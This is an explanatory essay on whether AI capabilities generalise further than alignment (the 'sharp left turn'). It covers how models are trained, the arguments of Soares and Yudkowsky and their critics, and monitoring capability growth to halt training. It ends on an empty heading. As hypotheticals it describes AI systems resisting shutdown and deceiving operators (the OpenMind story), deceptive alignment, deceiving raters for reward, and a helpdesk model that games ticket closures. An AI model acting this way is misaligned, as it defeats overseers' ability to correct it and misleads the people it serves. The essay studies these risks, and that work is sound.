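# Capabilities generalising faster than alignment, and monitoring capability growth to halt training in time

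## Training, generalisation and the origin of the worry

According to one hypothesis in AI safety research, capabilities generalise further than alignment. If an AI system becomes able to act competently in situations far removed from its training, its skills will carry over to them, but the good conduct its developers trained into it, such as honesty or accepting shutdown, will not carry over as far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the hypothesis in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, devoted a post to it the same month, titled *A central AI alignment problem*. Other researchers reject the hypothesis, and some argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One proposed remedy is to model and measure a system's capabilities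 during training, and to halt training before they rise sharply.

### How developers train a model

Today's leading AI systems run on neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Developers start with random weights, run examples through the network and let an algorithm adjust the weights to improve the outputs. "Model" usually means a network together with its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides training into a very large first stage, pretraining, and a later stage, post-training.

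In pretraining, a language model's task is to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

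Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is about 4.6. The loss falls to about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and to about 0.01 at 0.99. The training algorithm, gradient descent, averages the loss over a large batch of tokens and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that average. It then moves every weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process with the next batch.

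Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images in the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with many skills that no one selected individually. A network that encodes some chemistry will predict the next line of a chemistry textbook better than one that does not, so lowering the loss tends to build knowledge of chemistry, and the same applies to programming or French. The loss does not depend on whether a passage is true or decent, so a base model can continue a fraudulent email as fluently as a medical leaflet.

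Post-training further adjusts the pretrained model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, but on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a whole answer or a series of actions, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. Because this requires only a way to score outputs, with no text to copy, it can strengthen a solution that no person has written down.

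In mathematics and programming an automatic check can supply the reward: the final answer matches, or the program passes its tests. No such check exists for honesty or good judgement, and there developers turn to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe this model of human preferences as a core piece of the method, because it then acts as the reward function. In the usual formulation the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

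P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by two points, the probability is about 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes AI feedback, in which a model, instead of a person, compares the answers using written principles.

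Much of what developers call alignment training uses human and AI feedback. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's skills, and it rewards outputs regardless of the internal process that produced them. So two networks that work quite differently inside can earn the same reward on every training example and still behave differently after training.

Compute, which matters for any plan to halt training, is short for computational resources, chiefly chips and the time they run. Researchers usually measure the compute of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so training a network of 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can fix that figure before a run starts, but they find out what the model can do by testing it.

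A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. Developers save checkpoints regularly, partly to avoid losing the whole run to a hardware failure, and they can test each one as if it were a finished model. Halting a run means making no further changes to the weights. Developers can later resume from the last checkpoint or go back to an earlier one. A halt can also come after pretraining. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, so a halting rule that covered only pretraining would miss much of the growth.

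### Capability, alignment and unfamiliar situations

A capability is something a system can do when it tries, whatever its goal. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of its developers, its users or society at large. An alignment property is a feature of a system's goals or behaviour that its developers want, such as honesty or a willingness to let operators shut it down.

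Writing a convincing lie is a capability, while not telling lies is an alignment property. It can be hard for an observer to distinguish alignment from a lack of capability, because a model that never deceives anyone may be honest or may be too weak to keep a false story consistent.

Generalisation means performing or behaving as intended on inputs unlike those in training. Every useful model generalises to some extent, because no training set contains every question that users will ask. The training distribution is the range of situations in training, together with how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system now encounters. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes distribution shift as a very widely documented phenomenon in AI systems. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From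 a Mentor* (2024) mentions mundane causes such as people and other agents who get in the way, materials that a robot's attachments cannot handle, and mechanical wear.

Yudkowsky adds two causes of distribution shift that apply to very powerful systems. First, developers cannot train a system by letting it attempt lethal acts and then penalising them, so they have to train it where its mistakes are survivable, and its good conduct must then carry over to settings where mistakes would be fatal. Second, he counts a large rise in intelligence as a drastic shift in itself, because it gives the system new options and new ways of thinking. If he is right about the second cause, a system could move outside its training distribution while still in the laboratory.

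A skill can carry over to a new setting even when a rule of conduct learned alongside it does not. For example, someone learns to drive in a town with a speed camera on every street, and by the end of her lessons she handles the car well and keeps to the speed limit. When she moves to the countryside, where there are no cameras, steering and braking work much as they did in town, but whether she keeps to the limit depends on what she took from her lessons. She will still keep to it if she came to respect it, but if she learned only to avoid fines, she will speed, and her skill will let her go much faster than a clumsy driver could. Her instructor could not have told in town which she had learned, because both lessons produced the same driving there. Her skill has limits too, and she may crash on an icy mountain road even if she respects the speed limit.

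In the terms of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), the ditch is a capability misgeneralisation, in which a system acts incompetently outside its training distribution. The speeding is a goal misgeneralisation, in which the system competently advances an unintended goal. The paper also describes a practical consequence for systems that plan by predicting the effects of their actions and then rating them. Better predictions make such a system less clumsy, but if its ratings are wrong, they also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. A developer who treats every failure as a lack of skill may therefore make some failures worse.

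*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* cautions that, in practice, a system with the wrong goal will often fail at its task too, which makes it hard to tell a goal failure from a capability failure. It adds that a system that fails badly enough is unlikely to reach users at all. The concern is therefore the narrower case of a system that has the wrong goal but still appears competent.

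### Where the worry comes from

The distinction between the two failures predates the essays of 2022. Langosco and colleagues (2021) formalised it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and presented what they called the first empirical demonstrations. One agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of a game level. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still got through the levels competently but ignored the coin. Results like this show that skill can carry over to new situations where the intended goal does not, but they don't show how often that happens or whether to expect it in systems much more capable than a game-playing agent.

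Yudkowsky was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Item 21 of his list ends with what he called the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He argued that contact with reality corrects a system's false beliefs in a way that it does not correct unwanted goals. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought the field was not on course to meet even that standard.

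Soares's post followed on 15 June 2022, according to LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* index. Soares called the gap between capabilities and alignment one of the most central technical challenges in the field, and said that every workable plan would probably have to face it. He thought the problem was within the reach of human science and compared it to problems that other sciences had mastered, but he was pessimistic because, as far as he could see, almost nobody was working on it. He also coined the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which systems start to work really well in domains that are far beyond their training and give them the means to reshape the world, while their alignment fails to keep up. The *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss such work, defines it more plainly as capabilities generalising across many domains as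 an AI trains, while alignment properties that held earlier fail to generalise.

Within weeks, in August 2022, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong began a series of responses that broke the scenario into separate claims and mechanisms. On 3 September Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda published a short post, *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*. Quintin Pope later criticised the comparison with human evolution that Soares had relied on. Steven Byrnes then set out the case, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy an AI has and how closely people supervise it.

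Perez and Nanda's title concerns what developers could do even if Soares is right. In his scenario, capability leaps and alignment fails at the same time. A developer who waited for clear misconduct before halting training would therefore act too late, because the system would already be highly capable. The warning would have to come from the growth of capability itself, and early enough to act on. Getting such a warning would be hard with present methods. Bengio and colleagues write that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why their models acquire new capabilities.

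This raises the questions of whether capabilities generalise further than alignment and, if such a transition is possible, whether developers could see it coming and stop training first.

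## What the claim says and what it does not say

People who argue about whether capabilities generalise further than alignment often have different claims in mind, and a plan to halt training can look promising under one and useless under another. "Further" refers to the range of situations, so the claim is that, outside training, a system acts competently in many situations where it does not act as its developers want. Situations in which it lacks competence matter less, because a system with bad goals and no skill achieves little. If alignment generalised further, the system would pursue the right goals clumsily in situations it could not yet handle.

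Such a gap can exist without any leap in capability. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports tests of language models on inputs whose form was changed but whose meaning was kept, as a simple cipher would do. The models kept much of their competence on these inputs. However, they complied with harmful instructions more often, gave up well-supported answers more often when a user pushed back, and relied more on stereotypes when the evidence was ambiguous. The amount of worsening differed between these three behaviours, and the researchers do not claim that every alignment property would weaken in the same way. Their result supports the claim that capabilities generalise "further" than alignment under a modest change in inputs, but it gives little guidance about what would happen after a large gain in capability.

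In its simplest form, "faster" means that a model acquires a skill at an earlier training checkpoint than the conduct that should govern it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope disputes a more specific form of the claim. He describes his opponents as expecting stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, to create an inner process that then gains capabilities much faster than gradient descent can add them. Their analogy is human civilisation, whose capabilities grew far faster than evolution could have improved people.

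A model might learn a skill in week three of training and the matching restraint in week five, and then show both everywhere. Its capabilities would have developed faster than its alignment but generalised no further. Another model might learn both together over several years but show the restraint only in situations that resemble its training, so its capabilities would generalise further than its alignment. In the first case, the developer could pause work on skills until the alignment training caught up. In the second, more of the same alignment training might never close the gap, and a halt would only give researchers time to look for a better method.

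Soares is also ambiguous about what happens to good conduct when capabilities leap. In one passage he writes that the system's alignment properties "are revealed to be shallow". On this account, the system fails because training never instilled honesty, not because honesty is fragile. Training instilled something else that produced honest answers in the situations developers tried, as with the driver who had learned only to avoid fines. Later, Soares writes that capability growth is "liable to break a bunch of your existing alignment properties", which implies that they were real until then.

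A reviewer of the post on LessWrong describes how real alignment might break. Early in a reinforcement learning run, a network may contain a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goal. A more unified, goal-directed system would earn more reward, so gradient descent moves the network towards one. But the unified system stores its goal differently, and nothing in the training signal requires that goal to match the old one. The reviewer complained that many readers missed this mechanism and took the post as only an observation that capabilities generalise more. The reviewer also admitted to not understanding the problem well. The account is an intuition about training, and the review gives no experimental support for it.

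A good enough method of reading a network's goals would detect shallow alignment before any leap in capabilities. But if the alignment was real and capability growth later breaks it, the same method would correctly find the system aligned, and developers would learn little about whether next month's checkpoint will be.

### The OpenMind story

Soares illustrates the turn with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments. The team describes an objective in English and successfully trains the systems to pursue it. Some game characters act as operators, and the systems learn to let these characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. In Minecraft, a game in which players dig up and rebuild a landscape, the systems learn not to strip-mine the terrain, as practice in having a low impact. The team also gives them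 moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and they learn the correct answers as easily as they learn anything else. The team concludes that it got lucky and that alignment was easy.

After the sharp left turn, Soares writes, the system still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to do, but it no longer accepts being shut down. It now tries to avoid shutdown and will deceive the operators if that is useful. Both trained behaviours had looked secure in testing. The first lasts because judging danger accurately is a capability, useful for almost any goal, whereas accepting shutdown is an alignment property that gets in the way of most goals.

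The moral dilemmas were probably OpenMind's most misleading test. Knowing which answer the examiners count as correct is a capability, and a system can have it whatever its own goals are. Soares expects AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. In the story, no test of conduct fails beforehand, so a rule for halting training would have had to rely on capability. Such a rule could have worked only if capability had risen slowly enough for someone to measure it on the way up.

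The story explains Soares's claim but is not evidence for it. He predicts that capabilities will at some point generalise very well, and that if they do, alignment will by default fail to follow. A critic can accept or reject each part separately. Soares does not call the failure inevitable. He writes that a solution would either keep the system aligned through the turn or make it aligned afterwards.

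### The scenario as separate claims

Claim 1 in the breakdown by Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong is that capabilities will generalise to many domains. That is, some system will accomplish impressive feats, or score highly on measures that people value, in domains for which nobody trained or tuned it. The scenario depends on this because no developer is going to train a system to disempower humanity, so a system that could do it would have to generalise from other things it had learned.

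Two optional claims make the scenario more dangerous. Claim 1a is that capabilities in different domains all generalise at the same time, and Claim 1b is that they do so in a discrete transition instead of continuously.

Claim 2 is that existing alignment techniques stop working during the transition, so developers need qualitatively different ones. This could happen because the new system's capability comes from something new, or because more of the same ingredients brought the system to a qualitatively higher level. Claim 3 is that humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system. They may not notice the transition, because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, or they may notice it but fail to make enough progress on alignment in time.

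| Claim | What monitoring and halting could do about it |
|---|---|
| 1: capabilities generalise far | A halt postpones this in the system concerned |
| 1a: in all domains at once | Tests in a harmless domain would also warn of dangerous skills |
| 1b: in a discrete transition | Developers would have to test very often or forecast the jump |
| 2: earlier alignment techniques fail | Nothing directly |
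| 3: humans do not notice | Monitoring addresses this directly |
| 3: humans cannot make progress in time | A halt adds time, which researchers must then use |

The full scenario requires Claims 1, 2 and 3 together, so its probability is a product:

P(scenario) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone estimates these at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a product of 0.2. If good monitoring and a credible halt lowered the last figure to 0.2, the product would fall to 0.08, even if alignment techniques were no more robust than before.

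The simultaneous gains described in Claim 1a would make a system more dangerous, but they would also make its growth easier to track, because developers could treat a jump in mathematical ability as a warning about bioengineering. If abilities in different domains improved separately, developers would have to test each dangerous skill on its own, including skills nobody had thought of.

The argument the four researchers list for Claim 3 is that people cannot coordinate to avoid building AGI, which a halt by a single company does not answer. A later review by one of the four compared the breakdown with the threat model their group found most plausible. That model includes far generalisation and a failure to intervene, but neither of the optional claims, and it probably relies on only a weaker version of Claim 2. For example, tools for reading a network's internal reasoning might fail to detect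 deception in a more powerful system, even though the alignment techniques were not fundamentally inadequate. Monitoring could therefore matter even if the sharp version of the story is wrong.

### How capabilities could spread far, and how they could jump

In most of the mechanisms that the four researchers propose for Claim 1, the system does some of its learning or reasoning outside gradient descent, much as human culture develops outside genetic evolution, and faster. Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics although they received no new data. In January 2025, he thought that publicly available AI models could not accumulate knowledge this way to any significant degree. Outside training, they could build on what they had worked out only within a context window,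 the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at once.

A more capable AI might write documents to itself or search for prompts that improve its performance. It might search through possible plans internally, reason about how to think better, or use other AI agents. Gradient descent might also produce a general method of learning that replaces a collection of domain-specific tricks, and the system would then learn new things much faster.

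Memory is another route. If developers let a system keep what it learns, its knowledge grows with use and may pass a critical point. Alignment methods that developers tested before that point would have appeared to work. Withholding memory might not prevent this, because people act on the system's outputs, and its later inputs then carry traces of what it wrote before. Some input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step in a certain field, might also shift a model into a more efficient way of thinking, so that compute that used to provide the equivalent of one day's thought would provide a week's.

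Because of these mechanisms, a plan that defines a halt as freezing the weights may not stop capability growth. A model that keeps notes can be more capable on Friday than on Monday with the same weights. Developers would also have to restrict its memory, tools and the compute it can use, and repeat their tests as it accumulated knowledge.

The four researchers' main idea of how a rapid transition could happen is a capability overhang. The system improves steadily at many skills, but one missing skill holds it back in many domains, and when that skill arrives the others suddenly become useful. Suppose a task requires ten skills, and a model performs nine of them correctly 95% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the task 0.95⁹ × 0.05 of the time, or about 3%. If the tenth skill also reaches 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time.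 The same would happen in every other task that needed the missing skill. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see this jump but miss the earlier, steady improvement in the other nine skills, which tracking each skill separately would have shown.

The missing skill might be situational awareness, the system's understanding of its place in the world, including how it is trained and deployed. A system that gained it could use this knowledge to plan, and so make better use of its existing skills. The researchers also mention the discovery of a better way to learn from low-quality data. They compare the transition to few-shot prompting, where a few examples in the prompt bring out an ability the trained model already had. The weights don't change at that moment, so alignment techniques that adjust the weights cannot act on the ability as it appears. Whether such jumps occur in practice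 is a separate, empirical question.

### Related failures and two hard cases

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself, and the improved version then does the same. Soares calls this one possible way to take a sharp left turn, but he does not think the turn requires it. He points out that humans far outstrip other animals even though they lack the understanding and control of their own minds that such a process would need. He is concerned with intelligence general enough to be dangerous, however it arises.

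Fast takeoff means a very rapid rise in the capability of AI systems in the world, whatever their goals. Goal misgeneralisation can occur in a system that isn't gaining any skill. The agent that ignored the relocated coin was no better at its game than before, so its failure was not a sharp left turn. Goal misgeneralisation would be one form of sharp left turn if the system's capabilities were also generalising.

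A deceptively aligned system already has an unwanted goal during training, and behaves well because it understands that doing so will protect the goal from correction. OpenMind's AI may instead have had no hidden goal and no understanding of its training until its capabilities generalised, and only then found deception useful. Tests for concealed motives might catch a deceptively aligned system early, but they would find nothing in a system that had not yet formed its bad goal.

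A harder case is a model that gains skills gradually over several years while its alignment falls further behind. Claims 1 and 2 hold, but Claim 1b does not. The short definition on LessWrong has no condition about speed and would cover this model, whereas Soares describes capabilities that leap and alignment that fails "in the same stroke". One commenter on Soares's post argued that gradual gains would leave people much better off, because developers could correct the system's conduct each time it began entering unfamiliar territory. The commenter added that this could fail if the system became so capable that people could no longer tell whether its outputs were good, and so could not correct it, or if another developer increased capability all at once.

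In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) use gradual growth to argue against the idea of a single critical step. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, from an "after", when alignment must already work. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long continuum between powerless systems and systems that could take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere along it, because nobody could easily shut the company down, but it could not easily conquer the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through similar intermediate stages, where people can observe problems and fix them.

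Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy that slow growth would hardly help. If people tried to enslave dragons that grew up slowly, the dragons would still turn on their captors once mature. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist and so cannot show whether slow growth helps, and that developers did make language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong. That record is evidence for correction by trial and error, but it comes from systems that could not seriously resist being changed, so it cannot settle what happens with more capable ones. Byrnes, who takes a middle position on speed, would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, but he expects people to waste the time.

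The opposite hard case is a model that improves sharply in mathematics, biology and persuasion within days and still accepts shutdown as readily as before. Claims 1, 1a and 1b hold, but Claim 2 is false, so this is a rapid gain in capability without a sharp left turn. Developers would struggle to tell that the model was safe, because one that had become deceptive could behave identically in tests. A halt based on capability would stop both models, so acting before misconduct appears means sometimes stopping a safe one.

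### Whether anything could prove the claim wrong

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory behind such scenarios cannot be tested. They argue that a theory of how training shapes motives should predict something about present systems, and that it is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent ones. They do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that AI with today's skills in language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly, and later declared their theory compatible with it. They also object to the argument that many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely. They write that many goals could also lead a coworker to bring homemade cookies to the office, yet nobody suspects poison without specific evidence.

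Soares had anticipated the charge in a note to his 2022 post. He wrote that a language model's success at learning to answer moral questions is not much evidence either way about the difficulty of alignment, and that he was saying so in advance so that nobody could later present such success as a refutation. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify the thresholds and only hoped to recognise them. A full superintelligence that arrived without such a turn would convince him, but too late to matter. He conceded that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected was already in, and he called this property of his model inconvenient.

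His reply partly answers the complaint about explanations after the fact, since he said beforehand that correct moral answers would not reassure him. It does much less to meet the demand for a test, because other people can't check a threshold that its proposer can't describe, and a developer couldn't base a stopping rule on it.

The separate claims are easier to test. Researchers can measure whether capabilities arrive in jumps. They can also train a model to behave well, increase its capability through one of the proposed mechanisms, such as a lasting memory, and check whether it still behaves well. If it did so through a series of larger and larger increases, Claim 2 would become less plausible, although researchers would still not have tested the step up to a system able to defeat its developers. The opposing view, that good behaviour will persist through that step, has the same gap in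 its evidence. Both views are compatible with friendly behaviour in weaker systems, so observing more of it does little to decide between them.

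## The argument that capabilities generalise further

If skills carry over to new situations further than good conduct does, something must cause the difference. Soares and Yudkowsky, whose list MIRI published, give much the same explanation, which comes down to four premises:

1. Accurate belief and effective planning have a common, simple structure, so many different training tasks push a system towards the same general skills.
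2. The world corrects false beliefs and bad plans wherever a system acts, but nothing outside training corrects a wrong goal.
3. What the system optimises for is therefore a free parameter, and many goals fit the same training record.
4. A capable system has instrumental reasons to resist constraints such as shutdown, meaning that resistance helps it achieve whatever else it is after.

Premise 1 gives a reason to expect skills to generalise widely. The difference between skills and goals comes from premises 2 and 3, so the conclusion depends mainly on them. Premise 4 concerns what a system with the wrong goal would do when people tried to correct it.

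### Why different tasks would build the same skills

Soares compares general skill to arithmetic. If four people pool their apples and divide them equally, each person's share follows from rules that also apply to coins or bricks. A network trained on enough such problems does best by learning to add and divide. He thinks that good reasoning has a similar logical structure, and that many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He calls this an "attractor well" because a training process that gets anywhere near general skill tends to move closer to it, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a basin.

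Another version of the argument uses description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of something. If the rules of good reasoning have a short description and the rules for doing what people want have a long one, a training process that favours simple solutions will probably find competent reasoning first. In one common formalisation, each extra bit halves a solution's starting weight, so a solution ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody has measured these lengths for human values or good reasoning. One of Soares's commenters quotes a writer who judges, from long practice at finding short descriptions, that human values "just don't seem like the right sort of thing" to have one.

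Another commenter had looked for such a basin and doubted that it exists, having found the foundations of probability theory, the scientific method and the theory of rational choice weaker than expected. Ideal reasoning also needs far more computation than any machine can perform. Real systems have to use approximations, which may not separate neatly into a goal and a general ability to pursue it.

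Soares can accept much of this. He says that humans aren't very lawful reasoners in any absolute sense, yet they outperform chimpanzees at an enormous range of tasks. His argument depends on the weaker claim that training can produce general skill in many different ways, and does not require a perfect theory of reasoning that they all approach. The wide range of skills that pretraining produces supports the weaker claim.

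One commenter accepted the basin, granting that there is a logical structure to solving scientific problems and another to pursuing goals coherently, which would include avoiding shutdown, but asked why an AI would not become superhuman at science long before it pursued goals in that way. Two abilities could be closely related in theory and still arrive decades apart. Matter and energy, for example, are equivalent, but the industrial revolution gave people vast amounts of energy without a practical way to turn it into matter, because a single gram corresponds to about 25 million kilowatt-hours.

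A partial answer is that a research project lasting months requires a system to keep pursuing an aim through setbacks, and a system that is good at getting round obstacles may treat an operator's interference as another obstacle. Answering a single scientific question requires much less persistence. If AI systems become skilled at science before they become persistent in pursuing goals, there could be a period in which they do valuable research, including research on alignment, without resisting control. To recognise that period, developers would have to measure the two abilities separately.

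### Feedback from the world and feedback from people

Suppose flawed training data leave a model believing that every fourth year is a leap year. When it later dates letters from the nineteenth century, the weekdays it calculates disagree with those printed in newspapers of the time. The year 1900 was not a leap year, so its weekdays for letters written before March 1900 are off by one. A capable model can trace the mistake and drop the rule without help from its developers, as long as it is trying to date the letters correctly.

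Suppose the same training also left the model with the slightly wrong goal of pleasing its users instead of helping them. The model may notice that it flatters people, but nothing it observes will contradict the goal. Whether it tries to change depends on its other goals. It might also want whatever its developers intended it to want, but training would have had to instil that goal correctly.

Yudkowsky argues that training corrects a model's faulty way of forming beliefs but can leave a faulty goal in place. Faulty beliefs lead to failed predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent then repairs the fault. But a goal that agrees with the loss on every training case causes no failed predictions and does not raise the loss, even if it departs from the developers' wishes elsewhere. He describes this as reality failing to "hit back".

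Developers can reply that they correct the model too, because human feedback changes the weights just as prediction errors do. Yudkowsky answers that the reward comes through people, so deceiving or replacing them can also produce a high reward. He adds that people who rate answers make systematic mistakes, and a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will predict the mistakes as well.

Systematic mistakes in training data are a bigger problem than random ones. If 5% of the answers in a set of sums are wrong at random, doing the arithmetic is still the best way to predict the answers, so the errors slow learning but do not change what the model should learn. But if raters tend to prefer a confident bluff to an honest "I don't know", and the bluff scores half a point higher in the formula for human preferences, they will choose it about 62% of the time. Ten thousand comparisons will measure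 that figure to within about half a percentage point, but they will not reduce it. A model trained hard to maximise the resulting score may then bluff in nearly all such cases.

People can repair this fault, for example by rewarding well-judged uncertainty, but they have to notice it first, and their judgement is another source of feedback with its own errors. Some alignment researchers conclude that feedback alone can never solve the problem. Others answer that this misunderstands what feedback is for, because a reward changes the model's weights and need not make the model pursue reward. On this view, developers need signals that build the right habits of thought, and an imperfect signal might do that even if it would be unsafe to maximise. The argument from feedback doesn't determine whether penalising every lie developers catch would make the model honest or teach it to avoid only the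 kinds of lies they catch.

The premise also overstates how well the world corrects beliefs. Byrnes lists fields with no ready test of who is right, including macroeconomics, military strategy and moral philosophy. A model could hold a bad economic theory for years without encountering decisive evidence against it. The premise still holds in a narrower form. After training ends, a system that acts in the world keeps receiving evidence about many of its beliefs, but correcting its goals requires people who can see that something is wrong and can still change it.

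### The argument from loss

Yudkowsky's contrast is about goals that match the loss in training. A related argument is that the intended goal may not match the loss even in training, because training environments never work quite as their designers imagine.

AI agents tend to gain general skills despite such flaws. For example, a programming error in a simulated shop might let an agent buy goods at yesterday's prices. An agent that learns to exploit the error has learned something false about shops, but it had to compare prices, remember them and plan ahead to do so. Almost any task with enough detail rewards these abilities, even when the task isn't what its designers intended. The designers therefore don't need to be very precise to produce a more capable agent.

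A good character may have no such advantage. An AI with the values its developers intended might tell raters things they don't want to hear, or spend some of its reasoning on whether a task was worth doing instead of on the answer. In either case it would score slightly worse, and gradient descent would favour a system that did neither. This would happen within the training distribution, before any question of generalisation arises. It is also a stronger claim than the one about a free parameter, because training would push the goal in the wrong direction rather than leave it alone.

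How much this matters depends on quantities that the argument leaves open. If the intended character lowers a model's score by one point in a million, other influences on training may outweigh the effect. If the model works hard because it cares about the people it is helping, it may lose nothing. Long reinforcement learning runs make the concern more serious because they give a model more freedom to find behaviour that its designers never considered, which makes it harder for them to guess which goals their scoring will favour.

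### Two goals with the same training record

Suppose a model is trained to run a company's technical helpdesk. It receives a reward of 1 whenever it closes a customer's ticket, but an automatic checker immediately reopens the ticket and cancels the reward if the fault remains. The model can therefore keep the reward only by repairing the fault. Training could produce a model whose goal is to repair faults or one whose goal is to close tickets.

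| Situation | Goal: repair faults | Goal: close tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with the checker running | Repairs the fault, reward 1 | Repairs the fault, reward 1 |
| In use, with no checker and a difficult fault | Leaves the ticket open and asks for help | Closes the ticket |
| In use, with a customer who keeps complaining | Investigates again | Persuades the customer to give up |
| The company plans to restore the checker | Has no reason to object | Expects fewer closed tickets |

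Nobody could tell from the training record which goal the model had learned, as with the driver who learned in a town full of speed cameras.

As an idealisation, treat training as a choice between the two goals by Bayes's rule. Both predict the training record equally well, so the record cancels out:

P(repair | record) / P(close | record) = P(repair) / P(close)

The right-hand side describes how readily the training process produces each goal before the record distinguishes between them. Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias. It depends on the network's design, its pretraining, the order of its training data and how strongly the training algorithm favours simple solutions.

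This exposes a weakness in arguments that only count possible goals. If a system will face twenty yes-or-no choices that never arose in training, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of behaviour consistent with its training, and its developers may want just one of them. Their chance of success need not be one in a million, because training can favour some patterns over others. Even more functions fit a set of solved mathematics problems but give nonsense on the next one, yet trained networks often solve it because of their inductive bias. Inductive bias might also favour the right goal. The free parameter means that the right goal is not guaranteed, but a prediction that training will usually miss it needs evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

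One reason for optimism is that a system represents its goals with the same internal model of the world that it uses for everything else. As that model improves, the system better understands what honesty involves or what counts as a repair, so a goal that refers to those concepts could generalise along with its knowledge. This is a good reply to the view that goals are separate parts that stay crude while the rest of the mind improves, but it assumes that the goal already refers to the right concept. The ticket-closing model also comes to understand repairs better, and uses that understanding to judge which customers will notice that they haven't received one. Connecting a network's goals to the intended concept is a large part of the alignment problem, and a better world model does not do this automatically.

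Some of Soares's commenters suggested that values have attractor basins too. One argued that any AI trained among other agents will learn to distinguish serving everybody's preferences from serving one party at the others' expense, and might settle into "do what is best for all". Another thought that methods of weighing values against each other might attract a mind even more strongly than general capability does, but expected willingness to accept correction to generalise very badly. A critic replied that "best" and "all" sound simple only because the words are short. To act on them, the critic said, a system must specify precisely whose interests count and what satisfies them, which can be done in a vast number of ways.

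In the same discussion, capabilities were compared in size to the Grand Canyon, and alignment with human values to a teacup. It is easy to land somewhere in the canyon and roll down, and a teacup carried along is likely to break on the way. The analogy expresses the pessimists' view clearly, but it depends on the alignment target being very small, and the two sides disagree about how small it is.

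*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether an AI's motivations have to hit a narrow target to be safe. It grants that present systems may behave well because of a mix of strange drives, and argues that a similar mix could produce equally good or better behaviour in more powerful systems. Image classifiers are a precedent, because they recognise objects in a somewhat inhuman way but may still be reliable enough for the job, even though they can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead them that would not fool a person. The precedent is less reassuring for a system that searches through many plans and picks the one it rates highest. Such a search can find the rare plan that the system rates too highly, much as someone designing an adversarial example looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong.

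### How a system could create its own distribution shift
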